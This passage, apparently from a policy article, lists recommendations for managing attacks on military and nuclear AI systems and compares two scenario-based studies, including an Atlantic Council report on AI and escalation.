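- share information with allies about threats, incidents and attribution
- review significant incidents afterwards to find their causes and effects
- build expertise that spans foreign policy, defense, security, cyber and AI testing
- make military and nuclear command systems more robust, with fallback options and recovery plans
- agree on red lines, responses and channels of communication with competitors

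Only the fifth would directly raise an attacker's costs. The second and third would help defenders notice attacks sooner, which shortens the time an attack remains useful. The rest are meant to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

The Atlantic Council's report, based on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, treats AI itself as less of a danger. It concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, and that physical damage and casualties will continue to drive escalation, whatever software is involved. However, it also finds that foreign interference can be hard to distinguish from a system failure and that AI leaves more room for miscalculation. Both studies rely on scenarios and expert judgment, so they show ways a crisis could develop but not how likely each one is.
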